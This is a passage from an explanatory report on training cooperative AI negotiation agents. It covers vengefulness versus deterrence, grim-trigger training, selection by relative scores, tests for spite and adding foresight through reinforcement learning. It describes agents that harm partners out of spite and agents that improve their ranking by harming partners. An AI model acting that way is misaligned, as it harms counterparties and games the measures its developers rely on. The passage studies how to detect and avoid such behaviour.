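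Training against vengefulness could also remove deterrence. If suppliers expect the purchasing agent never to retaliate, they will offer it worse deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be fairly small, partly because other parties may not know how spiteful an AI system is. Suppliers seem less likely to lack this knowledge about a widely used purchasing agent, because a supplier that deals with thousands of copies of the same model can learn exactly how much it will tolerate.

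Some kinds of training may unintentionally encourage vengefulness. Suppose two agents in training cooperate because both play grim trigger, which means defecting forever once the other defects. Neither ever defects, so neither has to carry out the punishment, and training provides no evidence that it is too harsh. Training an agent against earlier, greedier versions of itself should help, because it then has to punish some partners and gets less reward if it punishes them too harshly.

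Ranking agents by how far they beat their partners is also risky, because an agent can then improve its rank by harming its partner. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends selecting agents by their own scores instead. The choice of measure can change which agent wins. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, their rule had the highest average score even though it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings.

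Vengefulness is hard to test for in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always earns more in the current round. An agent that retaliates may be vengeful, but it may also be trying to deter its partner or just be greedy. A better test would let the agent give up 1 point to make a supplier that had cheated it lose 3. A vengeful agent would do this at any point in a contract, while an agent that wanted only to deter cheating would have a reason to do it in the middle but not in the last week, when the supplier could no longer respond.

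Even this test has an exception, because an agent might punish in the last week if it had committed in advance to punishing every offence. Suppliers that knew this would have a reason to stay honest to the end. The researchers would need to vary whether the supplier could have known about the commitment.

### Adding foresight

Nobody seems to have combined foresight training with any of these methods. The obvious way would be to start with a model trained on forward-looking reasoning, such as Liu and colleagues' adapter, and then correct its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The reward would matter at least as much as the starting model. Piche and colleagues' models were fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma until training on their own payoffs made them defect, and cooperation learned from examples might disappear just as easily.

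Advantage Alignment would be a better second stage, because it rewards cooperation only when the interaction has been going well. Starting with a more cooperative model might also mean fewer runs get stuck in mutual defection. But a model that always cooperates gives its copies nothing to punish, so it might take longer to learn to defend itself.

The method wouldn't necessarily improve the agent's reasoning, because it gives every word the agent writes in a turn the same credit as the move that follows. If the agent withholds payment from a cheating supplier for a bad reason and this works out well, the training reinforces the reason along with the move. Developers who want sound predictions would have to score the predictions separately, for instance by checking whether the supplier did what the agent expected.

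Foresight and retaliation can also lead to different moves. When the supplier demands full payment for poor goods every other week, an agent that takes the threat as fixed should accept, but one that has learned to respond to bad treatment should refuse. Refusing is better if the supplier learns from it to offer fairer terms, and worse if the supplier never changes.

An agent therefore has to predict both what its partner will do next week and how the partner will respond to a refusal. To learn this, it would need practice with some suppliers that back down when it refuses and some that don't. Weis and colleagues' random opponents had fixed strategies, and examples from games between cooperative copies would contain hardly any refusals.
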